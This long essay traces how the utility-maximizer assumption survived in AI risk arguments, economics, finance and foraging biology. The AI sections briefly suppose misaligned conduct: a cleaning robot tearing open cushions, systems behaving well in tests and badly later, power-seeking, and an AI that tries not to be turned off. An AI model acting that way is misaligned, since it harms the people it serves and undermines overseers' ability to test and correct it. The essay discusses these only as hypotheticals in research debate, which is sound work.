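Some assumptions last because people often hear the argument for them but rarely see anyone examine it. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worried about this in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The classic arguments had motivated millions of dollars in donations and many career changes. Yet apart from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, very little writing made the case that an AI accident could permanently ruin humanity's future, and few skeptical experts had examined that case point by point.

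Garfinkel had heard many of the reasons for expecting a sudden jump in AI capabilities only in conversation. One was a comparison with human evolution, and he knew of no write-up of it longer than about a page. Some people told him he was unfair to discount arguments just because nobody had written them up in detail. Despite his doubts about these arguments, he thought AI safety was among the best things to work on.

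Garfinkel also thinks that engineers usually develop an AI's goals and capabilities together. The ideal-agent model separates the utility function from the process that maximizes it, which makes it easy to imagine engineers making AI more and more capable while a separate group races to find the right goal. But the metal strip in a thermostat both makes it act as if it is trying to keep the temperature steady and enables it to succeed. A cleaning robot that only minimizes dust might rip open the couch cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want to use it, so developers would have to find a better way of giving it goals before they had a useful product. This is a good reason to expect developers to fix failures they can see, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well in tests and badly later.

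Tom Adamczewski, who worked at the same institute, described in 2019 how the arguments for AI risk had changed. *Superintelligence* had argued that the difficulty of alignment, combined with a sudden jump in capabilities, made catastrophe likely. Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano later made arguments that didn't depend on a sudden jump but still treated alignment as the source of the danger. Other people worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that gradually wears away human values. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that it wasn't always clear which argument motivated the people working on AI.

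The view that AI deserves priority outlasted one of its main premises. People may have been attached to the conclusion, or there may have been other good reasons for it all along. One commenter suggested a third explanation, that there had always been people with other worries and the field had grown to include them.

Adamczewski's history covers the sudden jump, not utility maximization, so it shows only that the field can give up an important assumption within a few years. But a participant in another forum discussion reported that researchers had once thought it safe to assume that an advanced AI of any design would maximize a utility function, and that many later rejected this assumption or decided it was empty. Someone replied that the earlier work might still have been necessary, because researchers may have had to work with utility functions to see what was wrong with assuming them.

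In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues collected and analyzed the text of alignment papers and forum posts, and found a fast-growing field with several subfields developing in parallel. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Neither study followed the utility-maximizer assumption from paper to paper.

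One way to test whether caveats disappear as an argument spreads is to take a paper that states its caveats clearly, such as the one that introduced mesa-optimizers, and count how many of the papers citing it repeat them. Nobody seems to have published such a count, so the evidence for lost caveats consists of individual examples. The later papers on the power-seeking theorem are a counterexample, because they kept most of their caveats.

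### Has the assumption lasted because it is a good one?

People might also have kept the utility maximizer because they looked for something better and didn't find it. Wei Dai defends studying goal-directed optimizers on roughly these grounds. He says theirs is the only known motivational structure that comes close to being stable when an agent can reflect on and change itself, though he doesn't rule out that someone will discover another.

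Turner partly agrees. He thinks training gives a system many partly separate motives, which he calls *shards*, and that different situations activate different ones. For example, an AI might care about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. If it daydreams about dogs when it should be working, it may end up with fewer of both, so making decisions more consistently would serve both motives. Turner thinks a wide range of such systems would eventually come to maximize expected utility.

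But he expects the system's existing motives to determine which utility function it settles on, so it would reject any function whose results were terrible by the standard of those motives, such as filling half the universe with tiny objects that barely count as dogs. Dai still wanted to know why such a system wouldn't become a dangerous optimizer. As with Grace and Shah, a lot depends on the system's initial motives.

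Researchers sometimes use the assumption where they could do without it. Krakovna and Kramar, for example, assumed optimality even though Turner and Tadepalli had already shown how to avoid doing so. This is a small sign of inertia, since researchers would presumably drop the assumption in such cases if it had lasted only because of its merits.

There are also signs that the entrenchment is fairly weak. Shah and Thornley both criticized coherence arguments from inside the field, and Shah had started by 2018. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner called maximizing an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from an advanced AI, and used his own theorem about optimal policies to explain why. The person who asked why maximizers were still the main example no longer expected them, but still planned to work on AI risk. Other kinds of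 goal-directed systems might also seek power, and humans might lose out in competition with AI.

Giving up the assumption is much easier for someone who argues informally than for someone who proves theorems, since a proof about maximizers doesn't automatically extend to other agents. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by studying what training actually produces. Hubinger and colleagues began to do this, though they still assumed that search would give a network a coherent objective.

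People also keep using the utility maximizer because it is easy to explain. The question about maximizers was partly a response to a tweet about an AI whose only goal is to make as many granite spheres as possible. One participant defended the tweet by saying its argument didn't really need a maximizer. An AI with a thousand equally alien goals would also be dangerous, they argued, as would one that pursued spheres for one second in every five and spent the other four trying not to be turned off. Another participant asked why people didn't use the thousand-goal example instead, and admitted to falling back on the paperclip example when explaining the risk to people outside the field.

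## The rational actor in economics and finance

Economists have relied on the utility maximizer for much longer than alignment researchers have, and they kept using it despite decades of evidence that people don't behave like one. Their standard defense comes from Milton Friedman's 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a history of financial theory, MacKenzie (2006) reports that the financial economist Merton Miller told him people at the University of Chicago took Friedman's view for granted: "Of course you don't worry about the assumptions."

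### Firms that act as if they maximize

Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts, not by how realistic its assumptions are. Someone could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that he solves equations before each one, even though he doesn't, because a player who couldn't get roughly the same results wouldn't be an expert. Friedman thought firms likewise act *as if* they knew all their costs and chose whatever earned the highest expected return, even if the owner says he sets prices by adding a bit to his average cost.

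Friedman offered two reasons to believe that firms behave like maximizers. One was the theory's record of predictions, which he admitted was very hard to document. The other was a kind of natural selection, in which firms that happen to behave like maximizers prosper and expand, while the others lose money and eventually close. He said it didn't matter whether a firm's behavior came from habit, chance or anything else.

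How firms make decisions matters, as the economist Sidney Winter pointed out in the 1960s. If a bakery picks its prices at random each morning, last year's profits don't help predict next year's prices, so selection can't favor profitable pricing. For selection to favor profitable behavior, firms have to keep doing what worked, and conditions have to stay the same long enough for it to keep working. Profits also have to determine who survives, which they may not if a firm has no competitors or a rich owner.

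Competition can select only among the firms that exist. Suppose the most profitable markup for a bakery is 30 percent, but the three bakeries in town charge 5, 20 and 60 percent. Competition may leave only the second, which still isn't maximizing profit. Survival also doesn't always favor the firm with the highest expected return. A firm that stakes everything each year on a venture with a 60 percent chance of tripling its money has an expected return of 80 percent a year, but only a 0.6 percent chance of lasting ten years.

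The selection argument also says little about consumers. A shopper who makes inconsistent choices may waste some money but doesn't go out of business.

Paul Samuelson, who did as much as anyone to make economics mathematical, rejected Friedman's view of assumptions. He agreed that every theory is somewhat inaccurate, but thought inaccuracy was always a fault. Musgrave later objected that Friedman had mixed up different kinds of assumption. Friedman conceded that a theory's success at one task doesn't guarantee its success at another. For example, a theory might correctly predict how a few large firms will set prices without being good evidence in court that they conspired.

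### Allais's two choices

Allais published his paradox in the same year as Friedman's essay. His original version had much larger prizes, shown here in millions of francs:

| Option | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

As in the smaller version, many people choose A over B but D over C. A and B pay the same in the last column, and so do C and D. Without that column, both choices are between a certain 100 million and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. Under the independence axiom, a shared column shouldn't affect the choice, so someone who takes A should also take C.

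Leonard Savage made the same choices as everyone else, even though his own axioms ruled them out. *As-If Behavioral Economics* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2010) recounts that he then thought it over, decided he had made a mistake, and changed his answer. Savage could therefore keep expected utility as a theory of how people *should* choose, but he had to admit that even one of its founders didn't naturally follow it.

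The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1979 that the problem didn't depend on enormous prizes. They used the smaller version, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds, when a typical family earned about 3,000 a month. Of 72 people, 82 percent preferred a certain 2,400 to a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. When both options were risky, 83 percent preferred a 33 percent chance of 2,500 to a 34 percent chance of 2,400. At least three fifths of the group made both choices, so the result didn't come from different people making each choice.

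Another of their experiments is harder to explain as a preference for certainty. They asked one group to imagine having received 1,000 pounds and then to choose between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more. They asked a second group to imagine having received 2,000 and then to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were therefore choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. But 84 percent of the first group took the certain amount, while 69 percent of the second group gambled. No utility function that depends only on the money people end up with can explain the difference.

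Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, *prospect theory*, values gains and losses from a reference point, such as what a person has now, and makes losses count for more than equal gains. It also replaces each probability $p$ with a weight $w(p)$, so that a simple gamble is worth

$$V=\sum_i w(p_i)\,v(x_i),$$

where $v(x_i)$ is the value of gaining or losing $x_i$. The weights make room for the Allais choices. If gaining nothing has a value of zero, the first choice in the smaller version requires

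$$v(2400) > w(0.66)\,v(2400)+w(0.33)\,v(2500),$$

and the second requires $w(0.33)\,v(2500) > w(0.34)\,v(2400)$. Together they imply that $w(0.66)+w(0.34)$ is less than 1, which is possible for the weights but not for ordinary probabilities.

### Keeping the formula and adding parameters

Prospect theory drops some important assumptions, but its agent still multiplies values by weights, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Berg and Gigerenzer see this as the latest stage of a long "repair program". Mathematicians once thought that a rational person would maximize expected money. Then they considered a game that pays 2 dollars if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 dollar to the expected payoff, so the game should be worth an infinite amount, yet nobody would pay much to play it. In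 1738, Daniel Bernoulli repaired the theory by replacing money with its logarithm, which makes the game worth 4 dollars if one ignores the player's other wealth. Expected utility later failed to account for the choices Allais described, and prospect theory adjusted the probabilities as well.

Berg and Gigerenzer find the same pattern throughout *behavioral economics*, the field that grew out of this work. One of their targets is a theory by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt about why people turn down unfair offers. In a two-person version, someone who receives $x$ while the other person receives a larger amount $y$ has a utility of

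$$U=x-\alpha(y-x),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much they mind being behind. (Another parameter covers being ahead.) Suppose one person proposes to keep 8 dollars out of 10, and the other can accept 2 or refuse and leave both with nothing. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, accepting is worth $2-0.5\times6=-1$, so the second person refuses. That fits how people often behave in experiments. But a researcher who infers $\alpha$ from the refusal and then uses $\alpha$ to explain the refusal has learned very little. The theory has to predict what the same person, or a similar group, will do in a different game.

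Extra parameters nearly always improve a model's fit to existing data. When researchers tuned a later version of prospect theory, with five adjustable parameters, to a set of 100 pairs of gambles, it matched the majority's choice in 99. With parameters from an earlier study, it predicted only 75 percent of majority choices. A simple rule with no adjustable parameters, which compares the gambles on one feature at a time and stops at the first big enough difference, predicted 85 percent. Gigerenzer helped to invent that rule, and other psychologists have disputed how well it does on different gambles, but their dispute doesn't affect the gap between 99 and 75 percent for prospect theory.

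Berg and Gigerenzer would prefer economists to study how people actually decide. House hunters, for instance, may rule out any home below a certain size without weighing its price or the local schools. This rule keeps the search manageable but doesn't fit the usual utility functions.

The old theory also survived as a standard of good choice. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1986 that economists should keep the descriptive and normative analysis of choice separate, and the economist Richard Thaler compared violations of the axioms to optical illusions, which show why people need rulers. Berg and Gigerenzer replied that a ruler can establish that two lines are equally long, but nothing comparable establishes that the Allais choices are wrong. They wanted evidence that people who break the axioms end up poorer, sicker or less happy, and said there was almost none. Syngjoo Choi and colleagues provided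 some in 2014, when they reported that among Dutch households, each standard deviation increase in consistency with utility maximization was associated with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. The study can't settle whether consistency made people richer, but it counts against the idea that inconsistency is harmless.

Behavioral economics was an accepted major field by the time of *Revision or Revolution?* (Schettkat, 2018), but economists could still ask whether it had replaced the neoclassical model or just added new terms to the utility function. Friedman had counted the lack of a widely accepted rival as strong indirect evidence for maximization, much as Yudkowsky later did for expected utility. But it is hard for a rival to get started when the existing theory can accommodate contrary findings by adding a parameter.

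### One agent for a whole economy

Macroeconomists often idealized further by replacing millions of households with a *representative agent*, a single imaginary consumer whose choices are supposed to match the households' combined choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that nothing justifies this, even if every real household maximizes utility perfectly.

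A small example shows the problem. Ann owns 18 loaves of bread and always wants to eat two loaves with each cheese. Ben owns 18 cheeses and always wants two cheeses with each loaf. They sell what they own at market prices and spend the money on the combination they like:

| Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | Ann wants | Ben wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 12 loaves, 6 cheeses | 6 loaves, 12 cheeses | 18 loaves, 18 cheeses |
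| $4 | $1 | 16 loaves, 8 cheeses | 3 loaves, 6 cheeses | 19 loaves, 14 cheeses |

When bread becomes four times as expensive, Ann and Ben together want more of it, because the price rise makes Ann, the bread lover, richer. Their combined purchases change from 18 loaves and 18 cheeses to 19 loaves and 14 cheeses. Ann and Ben each choose consistently, but a single person who wants more of both foods could not consistently make these combined choices. At the old prices, that person would have chosen the first bundle with a budget of 36 dollars, even though the second cost only 33. At the new prices, they would have chosen the second bundle, even though the first cost exactly their budget of 90 dollars.

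In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel showed that individual rationality places almost no restrictions on how a group's demand responds to prices. It doesn't guarantee that an economy has only one equilibrium, or that prices will return to an equilibrium after a disturbance. Macroeconomists wanted models that had both properties and rested on individual choice. According to Kirman, assuming a single agent was the easiest way to get all of this.

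Relying on a representative agent can also lead to bad policy advice. In a numerical example by Michael Jerison, the representative agent makes the same choices as the group, yet prefers one of two situations when every member of the group prefers the other. A new policy may even change which single agent would match the group. Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe found this with limits on how much investors can borrow to buy shares. Such limits affect only some investors, so the agent who represented the market before the change no longer represents it afterward.

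Other work has confirmed how special the conditions are. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv found that a single agent can have the same kind of preferences as the people it represents only if those people's utility functions are strongly restricted. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) simulated an economy of varied households and found that a single household could explain the economy's totals only if its tastes shifted over time or took a shape that economists normally rule out.

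Kirman had written that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial", but it was still central to many of the models that central banks used when the financial crisis began in 2007. In a model economy with only one household, nobody lends to anyone else, so a wave of mortgage defaults can't happen. Robert Solow complained to a committee of the US Congress in 2010 that these models treated a whole economy as if it were one person carrying out a rational long-term plan. Some earlier models had included borrowers and lenders, so some economists already knew about the problem, but the crisis made it much harder to ignore.

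Many macroeconomists now use models with households that differ in income, savings and debt. These differences affect predictions about policies such as tax rebates. Suppose the government sends every household 1,000 dollars. If 30 percent have no savings and spend all of it, while the rest spend 50 dollars each, the average household spends 335 dollars. A model with a single household that has savings would predict 50 dollars. Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante published an influential model with varied households in 2018. In it, interest rates affect spending mostly by changing people's incomes, whereas in the standard single-household model they mostly change how much the household wants to save.

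Economists replaced the single agent in these newer models, but the households usually still maximize expected utility. Better computers and detailed household data made the more realistic models practical to solve and test. A smaller group of researchers went further and simulated people who follow rules of thumb. Many models still include a representative household, alongside banks or a second type of household.

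### A formula that helped make itself true

Financial economics adds a complication, because people can act on a theory and so change what it describes. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, studied this in the history of stock options. A *call option* gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price by a set date. Suppose a share costs 100 dollars today and will be worth either 120 or 90 in a year. An option to buy it then for 100 will be worth 20 dollars or nothing. Someone who sells this option and buys two thirds of a share will have 60 dollars either way, since $80-20$ and $60-0$ are both 60. Ignoring interest, a guaranteed 60 dollars should cost 60 dollars today. Two thirds of a share costs 66.67, so the option should sell for the difference, 6.67, whatever the chances of the share rising or falling.

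In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula that extends this reasoning to prices that change continuously and traders who constantly adjust how many shares they hold. Robert Merton derived the same result in a different way. The formula depends on the share's *volatility*, which is how much its price fluctuates. With zero interest, a one-year option to buy a 100-dollar share for 100 dollars is worth about 8 dollars if the volatility is 20 percent a year, and about 12 if it is 30 percent. Traders can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the volatility implied by an option's market price. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same end date should imply the same volatility.

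Option prices did not at first fit the Black-Scholes formula well. Black and Scholes found only a rough match when they tested it on a New York broker's records, and early prices on the Chicago options exchange, which opened in 1973, were even further off. The formula also assumed that trading was free and that anyone could borrow at the lowest interest rate to buy shares, but commissions were high and US rules restricted such borrowing.

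By the late 1970s, the differences between market prices and the formula's prices had become too small to matter economically. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices. They used these to buy options that looked cheap and sell ones that looked expensive, which pushed market prices toward the formula's. The theory also made options trading seem respectable, and a lawyer for the Chicago exchange recalled that people had stopped calling it gambling. Regulators let professional options traders borrow more freely as long as their shareholdings stayed close to what the theory recommended, which made the theory's assumption that traders can borrow freely more accurate.

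Sociologists call this effect *performativity*. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, argued that option theory succeeded partly because markets changed to fit it, rather than because it had discovered an existing pattern. The evidence can't completely separate the theory's influence from other causes, such as technology that made trading cheaper. MacKenzie also rejects the idea that traders could have made any formula true by using it. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price, buyers at those prices would have kept losing money, and others would have easily profited at their expense.

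The close fit ended with the crash of October 19, 1987, when the main US stock index futures fell 29 percent in a day. Under the formula's assumption about how prices move, the probability of such a fall was about $10^{-160}$. Since then, options on the same stock index with the same expiry date have implied different volatilities, and protection against large falls has cost more than the formula's price. MacKenzie reports that the new pattern is too strong to be just a correction for the chance of another crash.

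The use of option theory may have contributed to the 1987 crash. Before the crash, many large investors protected themselves by selling as prices fell, following rules based on the theory. The theory assumed that their selling wouldn't affect prices, but so many sold at once that it probably did. Economists still dispute how much this contributed to the crash. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* treats the crash as its main example of how using a model can undermine the model's own assumptions.

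Prices moved toward the theory, but the theory did not turn the traders who set them into the selfish maximizers of economics textbooks. MacKenzie notes that people gave unpaid time to set up the Chicago exchange, work that a purely selfish trader would have left to others.

### Economists' data and alignment theorists' forecasts

Alignment researchers have used some of the same modeling choices and arguments as economists. The Boltzmann model of human choice still assumes a maximizer but adds a parameter for mistakes. The argument that competition will eliminate incoherent AI systems resembles Friedman's argument about firms and needs similar conditions. Training meets one of these conditions better than a market does, because it keeps the changes that improved a network's score. But the score corresponds to profit, and whether a high score requires maximizing anything else is a separate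 question.

Economists and alignment researchers also use the model for different purposes. An economist who wants to know whether a sugar tax will reduce sales needs only a rough account of many ordinary shoppers, whose individual oddities may cancel out. Bostrom and Omohundro wanted to know what a single, extremely capable system would do with options that no agent had ever had. Friedman's billiard player is a poor precedent for that kind of prediction, because people trust predictions about the player's shots after seeing the player make similar ones.

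Economics and early alignment research differ most in the evidence available to them. Economists could watch shoppers, question volunteers and check prices, while Omohundro in 2007 and Bostrom in 2012 were writing about machines that didn't yet exist. Omohundro and Bostrom couldn't apply Friedman's test of comparing predictions with outcomes, because there were no outcomes yet. That is a good reason not to blame them for failing to test their assumptions experimentally, as Kahneman and Tversky did, but it also means they couldn't claim the predictive success that Friedman used to excuse unrealistic assumptions.

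Performativity could matter more for AI than it did for finance. Traders could only push prices toward their formula, but engineers who think a good AI should maximize expected utility can try to build one that does. Text about AI may also influence the models trained on it. If future systems resemble the ideal agent, that might be partly because people used it as a design.

More data will help, but the history of economics suggests it may not be enough. Prospect theory came twenty-six years after Allais's paper, and most economists who accepted the evidence still kept some form of maximization. Option traders noticed much faster that their model was failing, because every trade gave them a price to compare with the formula and a wrong answer could bankrupt them.

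## Optimality models in biology and fisheries

Friedman's argument about competition depended on firms continuing to do whatever had earned them profits. Animals meet that condition more easily, because offspring inherit much of what helped their parents survive and breed. *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory* (Green, 1989) recounts that in 1966 biologists began publishing papers on how an animal *should* look for food. Their models led to a long series of informative experiments. By 1966, fisheries managers were already using a different optimum, the largest catch that a stock of fish can supply year after year. That optimum became a legal standard, and its misuse contributed to overfishing.

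### Building a foraging model

*Foraging Theory* (Stephens 1990) divides a foraging model into three parts: the decision, the currency and the constraints. In the best-known model, the decision is whether to eat each kind of prey when the animal comes across it. The currency, the thing the animal maximizes, is energy gained per unit of time over the long run. The constraints are that the animal can't search while it eats, that it meets prey one at a time and at random, that it recognizes each kind instantly, and that it already knows how common and how nourishing each kind is.

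Suppose a large worm gives a bird 8 units of energy and takes 4 seconds to eat, while a small worm gives 3 units and takes 3 seconds. If the bird has to search for an average of $T$ seconds to find a large worm, eating only large worms earns it

$$\frac{8}{T+4}$$

units per second. A small worm earns 1 unit per second while the bird is eating it, so it is worth eating only if $T$ is more than 4. When large worms are 10 seconds apart, a bird that eats nothing else gets 0.57 units per second and should take small ones too. When they are 2 seconds apart, it gets 1.33 and should leave the small ones alone.

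The number of small worms doesn't appear in this calculation, so a bird that should pass up one small worm should also pass up a hundred. The model also predicts that the bird will switch abruptly from eating every small worm to eating none when $T$ crosses 4.

The same reasoning can explain behavior that looks wasteful. UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses* describes crows that dug up clams on the shore and left many unopened. Opening a small clam takes time that a crow could spend finding and opening a bigger one.

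### Great tits at a conveyor belt

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977) tested the model on five captive birds in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*. John Krebs recalled in an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Krebs et al. 1977*, that he had caught four of them in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, and raised the fifth by hand. A moving belt carried pieces of mealworm past each bird. Some pieces were more profitable than others, and the researchers controlled how often each kind went by.

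When both kinds were scarce, the birds ate both. When the profitable kind came by more often, they ignored the other, no matter how common it was. The model had predicted this, though one might expect a bird to eat more of whatever is plentiful. But the birds became choosy gradually rather than in a single step. Krebs and his coauthors suggested that the birds were spending some time sampling to find out what was available.

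A later test, reported in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?* (Berec, Krivan and Berec, 2003), was less favorable to the model. It presented the prey in random order so that the birds couldn't predict what was coming next. The birds ate the better prey when they met it in 95 percent of cases. When the better prey was scarce enough that the model predicted the birds would eat everything, their treatment of the poorer prey was statistically indistinguishable from always attacking it in 77 percent of cases. When the better prey was common enough that the model predicted they would ignore the poorer prey, their behavior differed from always attacking it in 67 percent of cases, but no bird ignored it completely.

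Other animals show a similar pattern. Stephens and Krebs reviewed 125 studies of foraging and found only 11 that clearly matched a model's numerical predictions, though about 64 percent of the studies weren't designed to test them. The models did better at predicting the direction of a change. Animals usually prefer more profitable prey, and they nearly always stay longer at a patch of food when the next patch is further away. The prediction that an animal will always or never take a given kind of prey has consistently failed.

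Stephens argues that theorists could have guessed which predictions would hold up. Any model in which the animal maximizes its rate of gain predicts that it will stay longer when travel takes longer, whatever the other details. The always-or-never rule disappears if the animal's choices vary even slightly. Robustness analysis helped here by separating the predictions that depended on a convenient simplification from those that didn't, and experiments could then check both.

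### When a failed story gets a replacement

Biologists who explain a mismatch by adding to the model risk making the model impossible to refute. In 1979, the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of doing this routinely. They said biologists split an organism into traits, invented a story about what each trait was best for, and invented another story if the first one failed. They also said few biologists considered that a trait might be a by-product of something else, like the triangular spaces that appear wherever a builder rests a dome on arches.

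One of their examples was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs and found that the resident males were more aggressive before the eggs were laid than afterward. He concluded that they were guarding against raising another male's young. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have got used to the dummy, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers found no such guarding in eastern bluebirds, they explained that as an adaptation too, suggesting that an eastern male who drove away his mate risked being left without one because replacements were scarce.

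The same complaint applies to the suggestion that great tits were sampling. Krebs and his coauthors admitted in the paper that they couldn't tell deliberate sampling from mistakes until someone devised a specific model of sampling. Krebs told Sridhar that such a model did follow, and that the original theory had needed a correction, which appeared in 1981.

Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, went further than Gould and Lewontin. They argued that nobody should expect animals to be optimal and that nobody can test whether they are. The biologists Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that optimality models were never meant to test this. In their account, a modeler assumes that selection has improved the trait and tests a guess about the conditions under which selection acted, including the constraints. Parker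 had calculated, for example, that a male dung fly should mate for 41 minutes before leaving to look for another female, and the flies took about 36. On this view, the five-minute gap is a reason to look for a disadvantage that the calculation left out, and is little evidence about whether flies are perfect.

This reply works only if the revised model can also fail. Houston, Krebs and Erichsen (1980), in *Optimal prey choice and discrimination time in the great tit*, added one constraint, the time a bird needs to tell two kinds of prey apart, and tested the new model on five birds. The extra constraint has consequences of its own. Suppose large worms are 2 seconds of searching apart, with two small ones in between. A bird that recognizes them instantly gets 1.33 units per second by eating only large worms and 1.17 by eating everything. If it needs half a second to inspect each worm, being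 choosy earns only

$$\frac{8}{2+1.5+4}=1.07,$$

so it should eat everything without looking. The number of small worms now matters, which the original model ruled out, and an experimenter can check whether it does.

Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, similarly modeled birds hunting prey that is hard to see. Their model predicted that a bird would attack such prey some of the time. The frequency of attacks by great tits changed in the predicted direction, but slowly. The birds' behavior suited average conditions over many hours, including some from the previous day.

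Sometimes the models maximized the wrong currency. Yellow-eyed juncos that were getting enough food to maintain their weight preferred a steady supply, but hungry ones preferred a variable supply with the same average. If a bird needs 12 units to survive the night, it will die on a guaranteed 10, while an even chance of 5 or 15 gives it a 50 percent chance of surviving. A model that maximizes the long-run average can't explain the juncos' preference, and Stephens gave up strict rate maximization partly for this reason. He kept the weaker claim that animals tend to choose more food in less time.

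### A bet about genes

Foraging models also leave out genetics. In 1984, the biologist Alan Grafen named this omission the *phenotypic gambit*. A biologist who takes the gambit studies a trait as if each possible version of it had its own gene, passed on intact, and as if mutation had given every version a chance to spread. Grafen knew that the real genetics is nearly always more complicated. He called the approach a gambit so that people would remember it was a bet that these complications usually don't change which version wins.

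Optimality models that ignore genetics can make wrong predictions. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do best, because they are protected from malaria without having the disease that two copies cause. But they can't reliably pass this advantage on, since a quarter of the children of two such people inherit two copies. Suppose people with no copies are 20 percent less likely to survive and have children than people with one copy, and people with two copies never do. The population then settles with only 28 percent of newborns having one copy and 69 percent having no protection. A model that ignored genetics would predict that everyone has one copy.

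The gambit is safer for some traits than for others. Orzack and Sober (1994) explain in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism* that modelers expect selection to overcome genetic obstacles when a trait matters a lot for reproduction, as feeding does. Biologists can take the gambit without believing that selection is the only important force in evolution, and *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) argues for keeping the method separate from that belief. There is less agreement about how long biologists should use the method. Lewontin thought they should phase out optimality models as they learned more genetics, according to *Optimality Explanations*, which would make ignoring genes a temporary, Galilean idealization.

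In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha asked the broader question of when a biologist is justified in treating an evolved thing as an agent with a goal. He answered that its traits must have *unity of purpose*, meaning that they evolved because they contribute to the same overall end. A great tit's eyes, beak and appetite all help it to survive and breed, so it makes sense to ask what the bird is trying to achieve. Unity can break down, as in house mice that carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype. A male carrier passes it to about 90 percent of his offspring instead of the usual half, although inheriting two copies typically kills a mouse or leaves a male sterile. What helps the t haplotype spread therefore harms the mouse, and treating the mouse as a single agent hides this conflict.

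Okasha is much more doubtful about treating natural selection as an agent that chooses the best design. For AI, his condition suggests checking whether a system's parts serve a single goal before asking what the system wants. A system containing Demski and Garrabrant's money-making subsystem would fail that test.

### The largest steady catch

Fisheries biologists start with a population instead of an animal. A small stock of fish grows slowly because it has few parents, and a very large one grows slowly because food and space run short. The usual equation for this is *logistic growth*,

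$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right),$$

where $N$ is the size of the stock, $K$ is its size without fishing, and $r$ is its growth rate when it has plenty of room. Managers can take exactly this growth each year without changing the stock. Growth is fastest when $N$ is half of $K$, and the catch at that point, $rK/4$, is the *maximum sustainable yield*, or MSY.

With $r=0.4$ and $K=100{,}000$ tonnes, the MSY is 10,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 50,000. Now suppose managers believe that $r$ is 0.5. They set a quota of 12,500 tonnes, which is more than the stock can replace at any size, so it shrinks every year. If they begin with an unfished stock and apply the equation once a year, this is what they expect and what they get:

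| Years of fishing | Stock the managers expect (tonnes) | Actual stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75,800 | 73,400 |
| 5 | 70,000 | 64,800 |
| 10 | 62,900 | 50,500 |
| 20 | 57,700 | 16,300 |

In year 23, there aren't enough fish left to fill the quota. The managers get little early warning, because they expected the stock to fall at first and a 3 percent difference after three years is easy to miss when counting fish. After ten years, the stock is almost exactly at the theory's target size.

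An equally large mistake in the other direction would do much less harm. With a quota of 7,500 tonnes, the fishery would catch a quarter less than it could, and the stock would remain at 75,000 tonnes.

MSY's origins were partly political. Tsikliras and Froese (2019) trace the idea back about 100 years and date its formulation to the 1930s. According to *MSY needs no epitaph* (Pauly and Froese, 2020), the first version to guide policy was a bell-shaped curve that Wilbert Chapman published in a US State Department magazine in 1949. Chapman never gave a reason for the shape. By this curve, Pacific tuna off Latin America, which American boats wanted to catch, were underfished, and Alaskan salmon, which Japan wanted to catch, were already overfished. The curve became a basis for international negotiations. The biologist Milner Schaefer supplied the logistic version in 1954.

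By the 1970s, managers were using maximum sustained yield (MSY) to set target catches for heavily fished stocks. Gulland and Boerema, in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels*, warned that MSY wasn't an adequate guide where the biology was complicated, and proposed several other measures. Larkin (1977), in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*, declared the idea dead and wrote a mock tombstone verse criticizing it for recommending catches that were too high.

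Logistic growth leaves out several things that matter to fishery managers. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, explains that models of this kind treat the population as a black box in which the same amount of fishing always eventually leads to the same catch. But the carrying capacity, $K$, can change. Lobsters in the Gulf of Maine and squid in many seas have become more plentiful, partly because people caught the large fish that ate them. Managers also can't get the maximum from both cod and sprat at the same time, because cod eat sprat.

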